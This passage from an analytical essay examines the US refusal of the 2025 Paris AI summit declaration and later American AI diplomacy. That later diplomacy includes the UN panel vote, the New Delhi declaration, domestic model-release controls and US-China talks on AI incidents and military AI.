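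According to the Oxford paper, American pressure, including tariff threats and the failure to join multilateral efforts, was pushing the EU towards lighter regulation. If so, refusing was useful to the administration as a bargaining move. But at the summit itself Macron and von der Leyen both promised to cut red tape, so Europe had begun to move before anyone could react to the refusal.

Given the administration's aims, refusing was defensible. The declaration offered the United States very little, and it endorsed UN goals and bodies that the administration did not want to strengthen. Refusing without an explanation is harder to defend. Governments often join a statement and publish a note on the parts they do not accept, and Italy had already reserved its position on the public-interest platform. Britain also refused, but gave its reasons in a couple of sentences. Because Washington did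 neither, other governments could not tell whether different wording would have won its support, and much of the press took a speech about European law as the reason for the refusal.

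## What the refusal signalled for international cooperation on AI safety

The American refusal fits two different accounts of US policy. In one, the United States was withdrawing from international cooperation on AI safety. Axios (2025) leaned toward this account seven months after the summit, warning that the country might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. In the other, the administration objected more narrowly to governance by the UN and similar bodies, but would still work with other governments on technical questions and in bilateral talks.

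Both accounts predict American hostility to the UN's work on AI, so evidence of that hostility does not favor either one. Outside the UN, the withdrawal account predicts that the United States would refuse the next summit's declaration whatever its wording, and avoid safety talks with other governments. The account based on a narrower objection predicts that it would sign a text without the parts it objected to, and continue safety work wherever it had a say over the terms.

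### The UN and other standing bodies

In July 2025, the administration published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) quotes the plan's criticism of the UN, the OECD and the G7 for "advocating burdensome regulation" and for promoting cultural agendas "that do not align with American values". In the plan, the administration also objected to Chinese companies' influence on such bodies. The inclusion of the G7 and the OECD would be surprising if the administration objected only to the UN, because the G7 is a small group of American allies and the first Trump administration had backed the OECD's AI principles in 2019.

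But the plan does not call for leaving these organisations. It recommends that federal agencies use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for the administration's preferred approach to AI governance, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. This suggests that the government intends to stay in them.

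The plan's foreign policy chapter pairs this lobbying with exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on chips. An executive order on AI exports issued the same month has a similar aim, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as the worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. The administration evidently wanted other countries to share some rules on AI, as long as those rules were American and came with American products.

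Kratsios took this position to the UN Security Council in September 2025, rejecting all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day the General Assembly held the opening session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the two UN bodies that the Paris declaration had endorsed. The session was a debate and had no power to control AI.

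In the same speech, according to CSIS, Kratsios called existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation". This is better evidence of withdrawal than his attack on global governance, because he was dismissing a large part of what earlier safety cooperation had been about. A government can distrust the UN and still worry about losing control of AI, a danger the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley.

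The General Assembly had set up the dialogue and the scientific panel by a resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* mentions that the United States cast the only vote against a different resolution that day, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

The United States clearly opposed the panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on appointing its 40 members. The Assembly can make such appointments without a vote, as it did at the same meeting for two members of a UN inspection body, one of them American, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the AI panel. The result was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, with only Paraguay joining the United States in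 voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about an expert whom Russia had nominated.

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the American mission whom Newsday identifies as the speaker, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anyone. Its job is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Her objection makes more sense as a worry that governments might later base regulation on those reports. The same soft-law argument could justify refusing the Paris declaration.

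Britain took a different line on the panel from the United States, so their joint refusal in Paris had not reflected a shared view of the UN. Britain's representative said that trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential, and asked the new members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. This suggests that Britain expected to read the reports.

### The New Delhi declaration

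The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, is the closest comparison with Paris because it belonged to the same series and ended with the same kind of non-binding declaration. The American delegation also brought a similar message. On 20 February, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP story in the Daily Tribune.

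The next day, the United States endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. Britain, China, Russia and Iran also signed, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. Three more countries joined afterwards, bringing the total to the 91 given in a summary of the text by Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site.

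The two declarations overlap a good deal. The New Delhi column below draws on those three accounts.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Closer coordination of governance; a commitment to start two UN bodies | International cooperation that respects national sovereignty |
| Sustainability | AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"; an observatory on energy use | A pillar on resilient, efficient and innovative AI systems |
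| Inclusion | Inclusive AI; a narrower digital divide; gender equality as a subject for reflection | Pillars on "democratizing AI resources" and on access for social empowerment; benefits shared equitably |
| Safety | Three sentences on trust, earlier summits and information integrity | A pillar on secure and trusted AI, as a foundation for public trust |

The biggest change is in governance. None of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars concerns the UN or any other governing body, and the text affirms national sovereignty, which Lovelace had cited in opposing the UN panel earlier that month. This fits the Financial Times's report that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off in Paris.

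On inclusion, the Paris and New Delhi declarations differ mostly in vocabulary. The New Delhi declaration's guiding principle is a Sanskrit phrase that Vikaspedia translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all", and it states that all of humanity should share equitably in AI's benefits. The United States signed it at a summit where Kratsios had called equity an ideological obsession. If American officials did push to remove "inclusive" from the Paris text, as the Times reported, they were probably objecting more to the word and its associations in American politics than to the goal of spreading AI's benefits. They may also have cared less about the word than the press reports suggested.

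The change from "sustainable" to "efficient" probably made the text easier for the United States to accept. Efficient systems may use less energy, but they are also cheaper to run, so a government that wants far more power for data centres can support efficiency without accepting any limit on growth.

The United States and China both signed the non-binding AI text in New Delhi, which makes two of the explanations for the Paris refusal harder to believe. China's participation cannot have been a fixed obstacle to signing. The administration also cannot have thought that every non-binding text on AI leads to global rules, or it would have refused this one as well.

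The United States may have signed the declaration at the India summit partly for reasons other than its wording. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter China's AI efforts (Fortune, 2026). Relations between the two countries were recovering from a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. The United States therefore had a good reason not to embarrass its host, and it might have signed a text closer to the Paris one for the same reason.

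The signature is also weak evidence of American interest in safety. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, so a government that had lost all interest in AI safety could have signed it without giving anything up. As in Seoul, the more practical promises came from leading AI companies. The Indian government announced these voluntary pledges separately as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

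### Controls at home

In June 2026, four months after the New Delhi summit, Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice.

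Seventeen months after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110 as too burdensome, the Trump administration took two models off the market. In one respect, this went further than the order, whose reporting rules gave officials no power to stop a release. The refusal in Paris did not reflect a lasting belief that governments should leave advanced AI alone.

Some of the new controls also applied abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that extends American licensing of advanced AI chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy. The administration had objected to international rules that it did not control, but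 this rule puts the kind of burden Vance had complained about in Paris on companies in five countries that had no vote on it.

### Talks with China

The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is only weak evidence against the view that the United States was withdrawing from international cooperation on AI safety, because a government can test models for its own purposes and share nothing. American talks with China are a better test of that view, because the administration had more reason to avoid cooperating with China than with any other country.

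*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the U.S. and Chinese governments held talks on AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on the technology. Xi then told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account covered in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

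The White House announced the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) listed a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with a meeting due by November. It also listed a communication channel for serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

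Both governments confirmed the plan, but neither gave much detail. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the working groups for keeping problems from escalating. An incident channel can be useful without a broad agreement. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network by accident, for instance, a quick and credible explanation could keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But officials would need to know in advance that such a case qualified for the channel.

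In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters story, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The network of safety institutes had set out to do something similar among allies in 2024. If the exchange takes place, the United States will be sharing safety methods with its main competitor, which is very hard to reconcile with a withdrawal from safety cooperation. The new American testing arrangements may have made the exchange easier by giving officials more experience to share.

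Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear because he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" by AI, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a small defensive drone. The story quotes no agreed text and mentions no progress on exchanging testing methods.

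A separate declaration at the Paris summit also dealt with human control over weapons. The administration was therefore willing to discuss a question from the summit's agenda, at least with one other major power. Bessent saw no conflict between such an agreement and competition over AI. In the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

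### What Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen

Earlier on 19 November, Trump had told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports disagree on one word of what he said next. Business Standard reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording and credits White House press pool reports. But Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which credits CBS News, both report that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

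The two words sound somewhat alike, so one group of reporters may have misheard. If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong regulation of any kind, five months after his officials had forced a company to withdraw its models. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting only international rules, which would match Kratsios's speeches, the vote on the UN panel and the domestic controls. "Globalist" fits the record better, but the press pool is a good source and Trump's remarks do not always match his administration's policy. In either case, his opposition to international rules had not softened since Paris, even though domestic controls had grown.

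The narrower account therefore explains the record better, but it needs correcting because the administration's Action Plan criticised the OECD and the G7 as well as the UN. The administration was willing to cooperate when it could choose its partners, shape the terms and remain free to make its own decisions. The talks with China meet all three conditions, and the New Delhi declaration was weak enough to meet the third.

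A working channel between the United States and China could do more in an emergency than a declaration with 60 signatures, because companies in those two countries build most of the world's strongest models. It would also be much easier to set up than a treaty. But it depends heavily on relations between two leaders, and it offers nothing to countries that would suffer from an AI accident they didn't cause. At the UN vote in February 2026, Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in governing AI. Of the governments she spoke for, only China has since gained a direct channel to Washington for AI incidents.
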